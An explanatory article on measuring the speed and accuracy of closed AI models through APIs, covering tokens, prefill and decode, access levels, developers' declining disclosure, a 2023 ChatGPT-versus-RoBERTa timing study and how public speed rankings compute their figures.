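# Evaluating closed AI models: what measured speed and accuracy can and cannot show

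## What is a closed model, and what can an outside tester not see?

A closed model is an AI model whose developer has not released its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Outsiders can at most send it inputs and read its replies. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on hardware of their choosing. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are closed. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking, were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Outsiders who want to know how fast or accurate the leading models are therefore have to send them requests over the internet and record the replies.

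### From prompt to answer

Suppose an analyst sends a model a headline and asks whether the news is bad for the company. Software first splits the text into tokens, the units a language model processes. A short, common word is usually one token, but a longer word may be several. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which may split into "com", "put" and "ation". The model then runs a long series of multiplications and additions on these tokens. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters in many papers, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. The calculation produces a probability for every token that could come next.

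A model answers in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, which yields the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Testers therefore report two figures. Time to first token is the number of seconds between sending the request and receiving the first piece of output. Output speed is the number of output tokens received per second, though testers differ on whether to include the wait for the first token.

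At each step, a sampling rule picks one token from the probabilities. With the "temperature" setting at zero, the rule always picks the most likely token, and higher settings make the choice more random. Even at zero, identical requests to a closed model can return different answers. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all lack an option for fully deterministic output.

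The arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips that perform many multiplications in parallel; Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best known. During decode, reading memory often limits speed more than arithmetic does, because the chip has to read the weights again for every token. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 billion bytes. Hardware that reads 3.5 trillion bytes a second needs 0.04 seconds to read them once, so a single request gets at most about 25 tokens a second, unless the provider uses further techniques.

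Quantization changes that calculation by storing the model's weights at lower precision. At one byte per weight, the same hardware needs 0.02 seconds per token, which raises the ceiling to 50 tokens a second, though the lower precision sometimes reduces quality. Providers also process many users' requests in one batch, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. When server load (the number of other requests the machines are handling) is high, a new request waits longer or its tokens arrive more slowly.

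The analyst's program sends requests to a model on someone else's servers through an API (application programming interface). An endpoint is one provider's API address for one named model, and a model can have several. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is sold by Anthropic and through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, according to TrustList's software directory entry *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). These four providers may use different chips or request queues. A snapshot is a dated version of a model that the provider says does not change. OpenAI's GPT-4o had three snapshots, from May, August and November 2024, so a tester who recorded only "GPT-4o" did not identify which one produced the answers.

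### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. It can make a model look better than it is when one answer is much more common than the others, so many studies also report an F1 score.

Say that 20 of 100 headlines are bad news. A model labels 16 headlines as bad, and 12 of those labels are right. Its precision, the share of its "bad" labels that are correct, is 12/16, or 0.75. (This has nothing to do with the numerical precision of the weights.) Its recall, the share of the truly bad headlines that it found, is 12/20, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

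F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

The model made 12 mistakes, 4 false alarms and 8 misses, so its accuracy is 88%. A program that labelled every headline "not bad" would reach 80% accuracy, but its F1 for bad news would be zero because it would find none. With three or more labels, testers compute F1 for each label and average the results. Some weight all labels equally and others weight each label by how common it is, so F1 scores from two studies are comparable only if both averaged in the same way.

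### Levels of access

The most open level that matters here is a model with downloadable weights, such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 (Lambert, 2026). A tester can run such a model on a known chip with no other users, and can keep a copy that never changes. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Open weights therefore do not show a tester what data the model was trained on. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with its full data recipe.

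The next level of access is an API open to anyone who pays. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Other models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, are available only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in security or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI also restricts its cybersecurity model to vetted users. Finally, some models have never been open to outsiders, such as BloombergGPT, the finance model that Bloomberg described in 2023.

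A company can choose different levels of access for different models. The French developer Mistral released Mistral 7B as an open-weight model and later kept its Medium 3 closed. API access also varies. Bucknall and Trager distinguish plain sampling, where the tester sees only text, from access to the probabilities behind each token and from control over the sampling rule. Fine-tuning a model, inspecting its internals and modifying them require deeper access. Bucknall and Trager reviewed published work and interviewed researchers, and concluded that plain sampling was enough for many evaluations of what a model can do. It was much less useful for explaining why, because researchers who did not know a model's architecture or training could not interpret what they had observed.

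### What the API hides

Michaelov and colleagues define a closed model as a whole system that takes in text, processes it with a hidden procedure, and outputs text. The procedure may include several language models and other software around them. A tester who measures speed and accuracy is therefore measuring the whole system, and cannot see much of what shaped the result.

| Hidden detail | Effect on measured speed | Effect on measured accuracy |
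|---|---|---|
| Hardware and serving software | Large | Usually small; rounding differs between set-ups and can tip a close choice between two tokens |
| Server load | Large, and variable from minute to minute | Usually small; the mix of requests in a batch can also alter rounding |
| Numerical precision (quantization) | Often large | Ranges from negligible to serious |
| System prompt (the provider's instructions, placed ahead of the user's text) | Small, unless it changes the length of answers | Can be large |
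| Filters and routing to other models | Some; checks take time, and a substitute model has its own speed | Large on the questions that trigger them |
| Hidden reasoning before the visible answer | Large | Often large, mostly upward |
| Model size | Large | Large; bigger models tend to score higher |
| Training data | None directly | Large; test questions may be among them |

Michaelov and colleagues cite many studies in which small changes to a prompt's wording altered a model's results, so a hidden system prompt could also affect them. Hidden system prompts are mainly found in chat products. A tester who uses an API can usually write the system prompt, but can't be sure whether the provider adds something to it.

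Filters can change which model answers. When Anthropic launched an earlier version of Fable in June 2026, it sent queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions, averaged over all users. A benchmark of security questions would presumably trigger the switch far more often. Anthropic announced the arrangement, but without that notice a tester would have credited Fable with Opus 4.8's answers.

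Speed is hard to interpret because many hidden details affect it at once. A reply that takes two seconds may come from a small model on crowded, older chips or a large one on new, nearly idle chips, and a tester can't tell which from the time alone. The provider can also sell the same model at more than one speed. Anthropic states that Fable 5.2 has an optional fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, so a tester who reports the model's speed needs to say which mode was timed.

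### How developers stopped disclosing

Leading developers used to publish much of this. When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it gave the model's size (175 billion weights) and the make-up of its training data. People usually date the change to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023). The report gives detailed test results, including a simulated bar exam score around the top 10% of candidates and 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. It discloses little about the model itself. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and OpenAI trained it on a mix of public and licensed data, then tuned it with human feedback. OpenAI withheld the size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Even the charts of how well OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's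 performance from smaller models show training compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's own.

Competition explains the whole list, but safety explains some items better than others. Safety is a good reason to withhold weights, since nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release, but it is harder to see what harm would follow from naming the chips that serve a model. OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details to additional third parties, but this doesn't help researchers outside that group. By October 2023, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University saw a general trend towards less transparency and gave OpenAI as the example, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023).

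That index has since become the main record of what AI companies disclose. Its team scores each company on 100 indicators, worth one point each, and two people score every indicator independently. The newest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies and their main models of that year, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. These scores are not directly comparable, because the team tightened its criteria, kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, and assessed a different set of companies. But some companies clearly withdrew information, such as OpenAI, which no longer named its compute provider in 2025 after naming Microsoft Azure in 2024.

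For someone timing or scoring closed models, a few indicators matter more than the total score. One is "benchmarked inference", which covers whether the developer states the time and computing power that a specified task takes on specified hardware. With that information, a tester could begin to separate the model's performance from the effects of the service around it. Only IBM and Writer, a business-software company, disclose it. The indicator belongs to a group about the model itself, which also covers size and architecture. OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI earned no points in that group.

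Companies also disclose little of what an outsider needs to check their accuracy claims. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

Developers that release their model weights tend to disclose more, but the link is loose. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones on average, yet three of the five (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) ranked in the bottom half. Writer, whose model is closed, came second overall with 72 points. A company can evidently keep its weights private and still publish most of what a tester needs.

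Developers that decline to disclose mostly cite competition again. Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google gave a more specific reason, which is the best case for extending the safety argument beyond weights. It said that figures for compute and size, combined with a description of the architecture and the training data, could help rivals or attackers reverse-engineer its methods. That reasoning applies better to training compute than to the precision or hardware used to run a finished model. The law may do more than persuasion to make developers disclose their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of what they trained on, and Wan and colleagues expected scores to rise from the 2026 edition onward as a result.

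## What did researchers learn when they timed ChatGPT against models on their own machine?

In *Zero is Not Hero Yet* (May 2023), Shah and Chava timed and scored ChatGPT against models they could run themselves. The usual way to classify financial text was to train a small model on thousands of hand-labelled examples. Shah and Chava wanted to know whether a general chatbot could do the job without those examples.

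The researchers gave the models four tasks. In the central-bank task, a model labeled sentences from the committee that sets US interest rates as hawkish (pointing to tighter monetary policy), dovish (pointing to looser policy) or neutral. In the sentiment task, it labeled financial news as positive, negative or neutral. The other two tasks were detecting numerical claims and finding the names of people, companies and places in a text (named entity recognition).

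The small model was RoBERTa, released in 2019, in a base version with about 125 million weights and a large version with about 355 million. Shah and Chava fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on labelled examples of each task. They compared it with three generative models that got instructions but no examples, a method called zero-shot prompting. ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) ran on OpenAI's servers, and they queried it through the API. Dolly-V2-12B and H2O-12B, two open-weight models with 12 billion weights each, ran on a single Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. They left out BloombergGPT because outsiders had no access to it.

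| Model | Where it ran | F1, central-bank task | F1, sentiment task | Time per central-bank sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | Researchers' machine | 0.699 | 0.974 | 3.85 milliseconds |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | OpenAI's servers | 0.584 | 0.893 | 3.91 seconds |

RoBERTa was more accurate on both tasks and far quicker. The accuracy result held up when Okamoto reused the same prompts about nine months later in *Benchmarking LLM Performance on Financial Tasks*. ChatGPT scored a little lower than before (0.551 and 0.857), and RoBERTa still led. Newer models have since closed the gap. A 2026 model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gives zero-shot GPT-5 an F1 of 0.713 on the central-bank task, slightly above RoBERTa-base's 2023 average, though the difference is smaller than the variation between Shah and Chava's own runs. Okamoto did not repeat the timings,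 which are harder to interpret than the accuracy scores.

### The 1,000-fold claim

Shah and Chava concluded that generative models take about 1,000 times longer than fine-tuned ones to label text. The central-bank figures are consistent with this, since 3,910 milliseconds divided by 3.85 is 1,016. But the ratio ranges from about 400 to about 3,400, depending on the task and the version of RoBERTa. It is smaller for RoBERTa-large than for RoBERTa-base because RoBERTa-large does more arithmetic per sentence.

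Much of the gap probably comes from the prompt, which required ChatGPT to give the label on the first line and "provide a short explanation in the second line". RoBERTa processes the sentence in one pass and returns a probability for each label, whereas ChatGPT had to generate its explanation one token at a time. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, calculates a reply's total time as the time to first token plus the average time between tokens multiplied by the number of tokens.

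By a rough calculation, most of the 3.91 seconds that Shah and Chava measured may have gone to writing the explanation. The developer Taivo Pungas timed GPT-3.5 in the same month, and each token took 73 milliseconds at OpenAI, according to the summary in Best of AI's *gpt 35 and gpt 4 response times*. If a label and a short explanation came to 40 tokens, writing them would have taken about 2.9 seconds, or three quarters of the measured time. A label alone, at two or three tokens, would have taken about 0.2 seconds. Pungas points out in *Speeding up LLM responses* that a classification can need only one output token.

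The explanation can't have improved the labels either, because ChatGPT wrote each label before explaining it. Shah and Chava could have cut off every reply after the first line and kept the same F1 scores.

Speed also depended on the provider. In Pungas's test, GPT-3.5 took 34 milliseconds per token on Microsoft's Azure service, less than half as long as on OpenAI's. Again assuming 40 tokens per sentence, a researcher using Azure would have waited about 1.5 seconds less for each one, with nominally the same model.

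RoBERTa's 3.85 milliseconds may also be an average across a batch of sentences. A GPU can label many sentences at once, and dividing the total time by the number of sentences gives a much smaller figure than the time any one of them took. Shah and Chava list the batch sizes they used in training but give none for labelling. The only clue is example code in gtfintechlab's *Fine-Tuned model for FOMC hawkish-dovish-neutral classification task*, a model card from the same research group, which labels sentences in batches of 128. If the timed runs used that setting, each batch took about half a second, and 3.85 milliseconds is that time divided by 128. ChatGPT's 3.91 seconds is the full time it took to return a label for one sentence.

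Some of the gap reflects a difference in computation. Dolly and H2O have almost 100 times as many weights as RoBERTa-base, so they need far more arithmetic for every token. ChatGPT probably needs more than RoBERTa too, but OpenAI has not disclosed the size of gpt-3.5-turbo. Its response times also depend on the network, any queue and unknown chips, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much of the 1,000-fold gap is due to the model.

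### Other set-ups give other ratios

Later comparisons of the same kind show how much the ratio depends on the set-up. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026) sorted survey responses at Walmart into 16 classes. GPT-3.5 took 6 hours for 10,000 records, 30 times as long as the 12 minutes a RoBERTa-based model took on an Nvidia T4, an older and slower GPU than the A6000. Most of the difference from Shah and Chava's result comes from the local model. GPT-3.5 was less than twice as fast as in 2023, but the RoBERTa model took about 19 times as long per item. The GPU, the length of the texts and the batch size could all have contributed.

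In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) removed two of the biggest imbalances. The large models were restricted to returning a label, which took one token for GPT-4o and five for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The small models ran behind their own web service, so requests to them also crossed a network. They had only two virtual processors and no GPU, which put them at a disadvantage. The table gives median times for two sentiment tests, SST-2 (short phrases from film reviews) and IMDB (whole reviews).

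| Comparison | RoBERTa | Large model through an API | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Chava, central-bank task | 3.85 ms | ChatGPT, 3,910 ms | 1,016 |
| Mathur and colleagues, survey responses | 72 ms | GPT-3.5, 2,160 ms | 30 |
| Valdes Gonzalez, SST-2 | 133 ms | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,394 ms | 10 |
| Valdes Gonzalez, SST-2 | 133 ms | GPT-4o, 377 ms | 2.8 |
| Valdes Gonzalez, IMDB | 622 ms | GPT-4o, 345 ms | 0.6 |

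*The figures from Mathur and colleagues are total time divided by the number of records. Those from Valdes Gonzalez are for zero-shot prompts.*

On whole reviews the order reversed, and GPT-4o took little more than half as long as RoBERTa. Longer texts slowed the two small models a great deal but hardly affected GPT-4o. Valdes Gonzalez nevertheless concludes that the small models have one to two orders of magnitude lower cost and latency. The cost figures support this, but the latency figures for GPT-4o do not.

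### ChatGPT against Dolly

ChatGPT was faster than Dolly-V2-12B on three of Shah and Chava's four tasks and slower on named entity recognition. These times can't show whether ChatGPT was usually the more efficient model.

A reader can calculate the minimum time Dolly needs to reply on an RTX A6000. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 24 billion bytes. The card reads 768 billion bytes a second, so each token takes at least 0.03 seconds and a 40-token reply takes at least 1.25 seconds. Outsiders can't do the same calculation for ChatGPT, which could have been larger than Dolly and still answered sooner if OpenAI had spread the work over several faster chips.

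Hosted models often run faster than local ones. *6G-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about mobile networks, found that even the smaller local models, running on one Nvidia A100, were 6 to 15 times slower than models behind APIs. It attributes the gap to the providers' optimised software, batching of requests and use of several accelerators at once. That is plausible, but the local and hosted models were also different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the serving system.

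The reversal on named entity recognition may be due more to the length of the answers than to the speed of the models. A full answer has to include every name in the text, so a model that ignores the instructions may finish sooner because it writes less. Okamoto notes that some models in the original study did fail to follow instructions.

The study's most telling comparison is between two open models, Dolly and H2O. Both were built on the same base model and ran on the same GPU, yet their labelling times differed by a factor of 5 to 10. Models of the same size and design should take about the same time per token on the same GPU, so the difference probably came from the number of tokens each model wrote and the software settings.

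One such setting changed a month before the paper came out. According to the change log of Databricks' *dolly-v2-12b* (2023), a developer switched on caching on 25 April "for better generation performance". Caching stores a model's intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. Testers who downloaded Dolly in mid-April could therefore have measured different speeds from those who downloaded it in May, even though the weights were identical. With an open-weight model, a tester can find such a cause and repeat the run, but if OpenAI changed a similar setting, its customers would see only that the replies came faster.

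### What the timings are good for

Shah and Chava's figures are still a sound record of what one group of users experienced in spring 2023. At the measured rates, ChatGPT needed about 32 minutes to label the 496 sentences in the central-bank test, and RoBERTa-base needed about two seconds. A million sentences would have taken ChatGPT 45 days and RoBERTa a little over an hour. Whatever the reason for the delay, ChatGPT was impractical for labeling a large dataset one request at a time with that prompt.

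That researcher had ways to speed things up, however. Classification requests do not depend on each other, so a program can send many at once. In an example on a second Microsoft page, parallel requests cut a job from 180 seconds to 2.5, a factor of 72. The same speedup would cut the 45 days to about 15 hours, if the provider's rate limits allowed it. The researcher could also put several items into one prompt. Mathur and colleagues found that this cut the cost of GPT-3.5 by 70% without harming its results, and that 20 items per prompt worked best.

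Putting several items in one prompt can also produce many unusable replies. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, tested prompts of ten items each on political texts. All five local models became 23% to 86% faster, and their average accuracy hardly changed. But on one task the open-weight Gemma 4 26B gave unusable replies for 72% of the items, and on another OpenAI's gpt-5.5 did so for 68%.

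The labelling times also leave out the work needed before RoBERTa can label anything. Mathur and colleagues say models of this type need thousands of labelled examples, while a large generative model needs one to five per class. Someone with 500 sentences and no labelled data would probably have finished sooner with ChatGPT, even at 3.91 seconds per sentence. RoBERTa saves time overall when the dataset is large or the same task is repeated often.

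The timings do not show what either model costs to run. In Valdes Gonzalez's IMDB test, RoBERTa took nearly twice as long as GPT-4o, but a million requests cost about $33 with RoBERTa and $843 with GPT-4o. The $843 is what the customer pays, and OpenAI's own costs are unknown. The timings also do not show how fast the model behind ChatGPT is, since a different prompt, provider or month would have given a different figure.

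### How researchers handle the comparison now

Several recent studies don't calculate a speed ratio between models they ran themselves and models they used through a company's service. *An Empirical Study on LLM-based Classification of Requirements-related Provisions in Food-safety Regulations* (2025) ran BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, on a free cloud GPU in batches of 16, and used GPT models through OpenAI's service. It calls the two sets of times "not directly comparable" and assesses only whether each was short enough for the job. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o both took about 0.7 seconds per item, which was fast enough for a task that had to be done once.

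Hilbig leaves API models out of the speed chart because their times mix the model's speed with server load, queues and network delays. The text reports API times of 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per item for reference. Typical times for the local models, all run on one MacBook, ranged from about 0.6 to 3.5 seconds. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026), which covers models that process images, also gives speeds only for local models in its main tables. Those models were timed on a single Nvidia H800, one image at a time, after warm-up runs.

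The opposite solution is to time every model through an API. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark of 304 models for Chinese-language tasks, timed even its 115 open-source models through commercial hosting services, from sending the request to receiving the last token. This is fairer to the open models, which no longer run on a workstation while the closed models run in a data centre, and it suits a developer choosing between services. But *ReLE* overstates the benefit when it says the method eliminates differences due to hardware. The hosts may use different chips and carry different loads, and the tester can't see the hardware behind the open models any more than the hardware behind the closed ones.

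Some studies still compare local and API times directly. *Orbit AI* (2026) tested question-answering systems for businesses and found that Llama 3.2 on a local machine took 6.3 seconds on average to answer a plain question, while Google's Gemini 3.5 FL took 1.3 seconds through an API. It could not explain the difference, partly because its logs left out details the testers could have recorded about the local machine's processor and how heavily the test used it.

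## What does a response time measured through an API contain?

Shah and Chava recorded 3.91 seconds for each ChatGPT reply, which included several steps besides the model's computation. A tester can separate some of these steps by noting when the reply starts and varying the length of the prompt.

### The steps between request and reply

| Step | What happens | What makes it longer |
|---|---|---|
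| Upload | The request crosses the internet to the provider | Distance; opening a new connection |
| Routing | The provider checks the account, may screen the prompt, and picks a machine | Filters; a distant data centre |
| Queueing | The request waits for room in a batch | Server load |
| Cache lookup | Software looks for stored results from an earlier prompt with the same beginning | Fetching the results from slow storage |
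| Prefill | The model processes the prompt and produces the first token | A long prompt; a large model |
| Decode | The model produces the remaining tokens | A long answer; a large model; a large batch |
| Return | The tokens travel back | Distance; sending tokens in groups |

A simple formula covers all seven steps:

total time = overhead + prefill(p) + (o − 1) · g

Here p is the number of prompt tokens, o is the number of output tokens, and g is the seconds per output token during decode. Overhead is the time spent on everything except prefill and decode. The formula uses o − 1 because prefill produces the first output token.

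Most APIs can send a reply as the model writes it, so a tester can record when the first token arrives. The time to first token is overhead plus prefill. Dividing the remaining response time by o − 1 gives g, which is an average because decoding speeds up when other requests leave the batch and slows down when they join.

Separating overhead from prefill takes more than one request. Suppose the first token arrives after 0.6 seconds for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and after 1.6 seconds for one of 11,000. The extra 10,000 tokens took one second, or 0.1 seconds per thousand, so prefill took about 0.1 seconds of the first request and overhead took the other 0.5. This estimate assumes that prefill time grows in proportion to prompt length, which is only roughly true for long prompts, and that both requests waited equally long in the queue. A tester can't check the second assumption but can repeat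 the pair of requests many times.

The network's minimum share is easier to calculate. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip to a data centre 4,000 kilometres away takes at least 40 milliseconds. That matters little in a ten-second reply. But in Valdes Gonzalez's test, GPT-4o took 377 milliseconds to return a one-token label, and if the data centre was that far away, the round trip took up at least a tenth of that time.

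### One reply, several speeds

Suppose a tester waits 2 seconds for the first token, and 500 tokens then arrive over 5 seconds. The output speed is 100 tokens per second if the tester counts only those 5 seconds, but about 71 if the tester also counts the wait.

The first figure measures only decode, while the second measures the whole wait and depends heavily on the length of the answer. With the same delay and pace, a 50-token reply and a 5,000-token reply would both score 100 by the first definition, but they would score 20 and 96 by the second. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, which sets out how the company behind the Intelligence Index times models, switched from the first definition to the second on 3 November 2026. A model's published speed could therefore have dropped that day without any change in the service.

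Testers also have to decide which tokens to count. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some providers charge for these reasoning tokens without showing them. If the model in the example first wrote 2,000 hidden tokens at the same pace, the wait would grow by 20 seconds to 22, and the 500 visible tokens would then arrive over 5 seconds. The tester could calculate four different speeds, depending on whether they counted the hidden tokens and whether they included the wait.

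| Tokens counted | Time counted | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 500 visible | 5 seconds of visible output | 100 |
| 500 visible | All 27 seconds | 19 |
| 2,500 in total | All 27 seconds | 93 |
| 2,500 in total | 5 seconds of visible output | 500 |

The last figure is wrong because the model generated most of those tokens before the five seconds began. This mistake is easy to make when a program takes the token count from the provider's bill but times only the visible text.

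Artificial Analysis counts all the tokens over the full time, as in the third row. It also reports the time to the first answer token, which would be 22 seconds here. Plain time to first token is a poor way to compare reasoning models, because it would be 2 seconds if the provider showed the reasoning and 22 if it hid it, although the customer would get the answer at the same moment.

Providers report the number of hidden tokens, and outsiders can't check it because they never receive the text. Visible tokens also vary in length, because models split text differently. Artificial Analysis used to count every model's output with one tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), but it now uses each provider's own count. If two models both write 75 words a second, and one splits them into 100 tokens and the other into 120, the second now looks 20% faster. The new counts match what customers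 pay for, but they are worse for comparing how quickly two models deliver text.

A model that generates tokens quickly can still be slow to answer. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave several models four maths problems without limiting the length of their answers. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, took less time per token than the larger Qwen2.5-72B but longer to finish, because it generated far more tokens.

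### How the same model gets faster or slower

Batching more requests together raises a provider's total output but slows each customer's reply. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) quotes results for one class of Nvidia system at two levels of load. With 5 requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens per second in total, or 161 for each request. With 1,536 requests at a time, the total rose about 61-fold, to 48,929, but each request got 32. At those rates, a 500-token reply would take about 3 seconds at the lower load and 16 at the higher one. The wait for the first token grew even more, from within 0.2 seconds for nine in ten requests to within 9.2 seconds.

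Prompt caching shortens prefill by keeping the intermediate results from one prompt and reusing them when another prompt starts with the same text. (The caching that sped up Dolly works within a single reply.) If c tokens of a p-token prompt are already in the cache, the model has to process only the remaining p − c. Agents, programs in which a model works through a task over many steps, benefit most because they resend a growing history at every step. In the coding and business tasks that NVIDIA (2026) describes, the median history grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. In *AgentX*, a benchmark built from long coding sessions, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that the cache supplied more than 95% of the tokens it could have. If the cache supplied 95% of a 200,000-token prompt, the model would have to process only 10,000 tokens.

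Customers can see very different response times from the same model on the same GPUs, depending on how the provider stores cached results. According to Nexithon Technologies, the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one eight-GPU machine with 512 active coding sessions. When they added shared storage for cached results, the share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. WEKA sells such storage, so it had a reason to choose a workload that showed a large benefit.

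Repeating one prompt can give a misleading average response time if the provider caches prompts. The first request runs the whole prefill, but later ones may reuse stored results and skip some of it. The average therefore depends on the number of repeats and how long the provider keeps those results. It also depends on routing, because a repeat may go to a machine that lacks them. Testers who want to time uncached prefill can put different text at the start of each prompt.

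Speculative decoding reduces g. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. It keeps them up to the first one it rejects and then adds one token of its own. In the standard form of the method, this does not change the distribution of the large model's answers. Take the 70-billion-weight model from the first section, with its ceiling of about 25 tokens a second for one user. If each pass accepts three guesses, it yields four tokens and the ceiling rises to 100 a second. If each pass accepts only one, the ceiling is 50. (Both figures ignore the time that the draft model takes.)

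With speculative decoding, speed depends on the content of the answer, since routine code is easier to guess than unusual prose. Artificial Analysis gives this as a reason for drawing its prompts from a large and varied set. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, which compares known chips running open-weight models, lists speculative and standard decoding separately. An outsider who times a closed model usually can't tell which method the provider used.

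### How much the times vary

Bian and colleagues measured how much response times vary for the same request. Every hour for five days in July 2025, they sent each model a request for a story from a machine in Wisconsin and capped the reply at 512 tokens. The prompt was one short paragraph, so prefill time was negligible, and the cap kept output length nearly constant. The response times therefore mostly reflected overhead and decoding speed.

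Response times for Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model accessed through the hosting company Together AI, ranged from 6.5 to 449.9 seconds, a 69-fold difference. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 4% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 37% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 135% for Llama-3.1-70B on Together AI. Gemini's result shows that response times through a public API can be quite steady.

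However, a few very slow replies can produce a high coefficient. Hourly calls over five days come to about 120 per model. If 119 of them took exactly the same time and one took 18 times as long, the coefficient would be about 135%. Differences between places are hard to interpret for the same reason. For Llama-3.1-70B, the coefficient was 135% from Wisconsin, 106% from Utah and 43% from South Carolina, but one or two unusually slow calls could account for much of the difference.

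On 24 July, Llama-3.1-405B answered faster than Llama-3.1-70B, although it has nearly six times as many weights. The sizes of these two models are public, but if they had been closed, a tester who guessed their sizes from that day's times would have put them in the wrong order.

Bian and colleagues suggest that the swings came from queues for scarce GPUs or from noise in the cloud infrastructure, but they did not measure how much batching, scheduling and the model's own computation each contributed. Their test of dedicated endpoints, where Together AI reserves machines for one customer, gives some support to the queueing explanation. Response times for the same models varied less there than on the shared service, as one would expect if other customers' requests caused much of the variation. The reserved machines may also have differed in other ways.

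Customers can also avoid some of the delay by paying OpenAI more for priority processing, which handles a request ahead of ordinary traffic or with more resources. In a three-day test by Bian and colleagues in September 2025, it cut GPT-4o's average response time from 9.39 seconds to 5.08 and the coefficient of variation from 26% to 16%. If the replies ran to the full 512 tokens, the average speed over the whole wait rose from about 55 tokens per second to about 101. The test recorded only total times, so it does not show whether priority requests skipped a queue, were decoded faster or both.

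Response times may also depend on the day of the week. *Agents of Discovery* (Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4.1 agents searched simulated particle-collider data for signs of a new particle. The experiment was repeated over five days in August or September 2025, including one weekend. Responses were quicker at the weekend, "presumably due to less load on the API". That is a reasonable guess, but one weekend is little evidence. The agents' calls also differed in number and length from run to run, so their response times are less comparable than those for a fixed prompt.

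### How Artificial Analysis ranks speed

Public speed rankings have to reduce these fluctuating times to one number per model. Artificial Analysis does this for closed and open-weight models, and its *Benchmarking Methodology* states that the results represent what customers experience, not the maximum performance possible on any hardware.

Under the method that took effect on 3 November 2026, the company tests four workloads. Three are single requests with prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. The fourth is an agentic task with several turns and tool calls, and the timer pauses while the tools run. The company runs all four under concurrent load, sending several requests at once. Within a run, it sends every endpoint the same prompts.

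A run takes place every six hours. For each workload, the company takes the median of each run's samples and averages those medians over the past five days, or up to 20 runs. The headline speed is the simple average of the workloads' results. A model's figure normally comes from its developer's own API. Until November, the headline speed was the 72-hour median for the 10,000-token workload alone, so the new figure covers more kinds of use and reacts more slowly to change.

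The averaging can distort the headline figures. If an endpoint can't accept a 100,000-token prompt, its figure averages only the other workloads. Long prompts take the longest to prefill, and output speed now includes the wait for the first token, so skipping that workload probably makes an endpoint look faster. The five-day window also covers different days of the week depending on when a figure is published. A figure published on a Friday evening may include no weekend runs, while one published on a Monday evening includes a whole weekend. If responses are quicker at weekends, the speeds in the ranking will rise and fall a little each week simply because the window moves.

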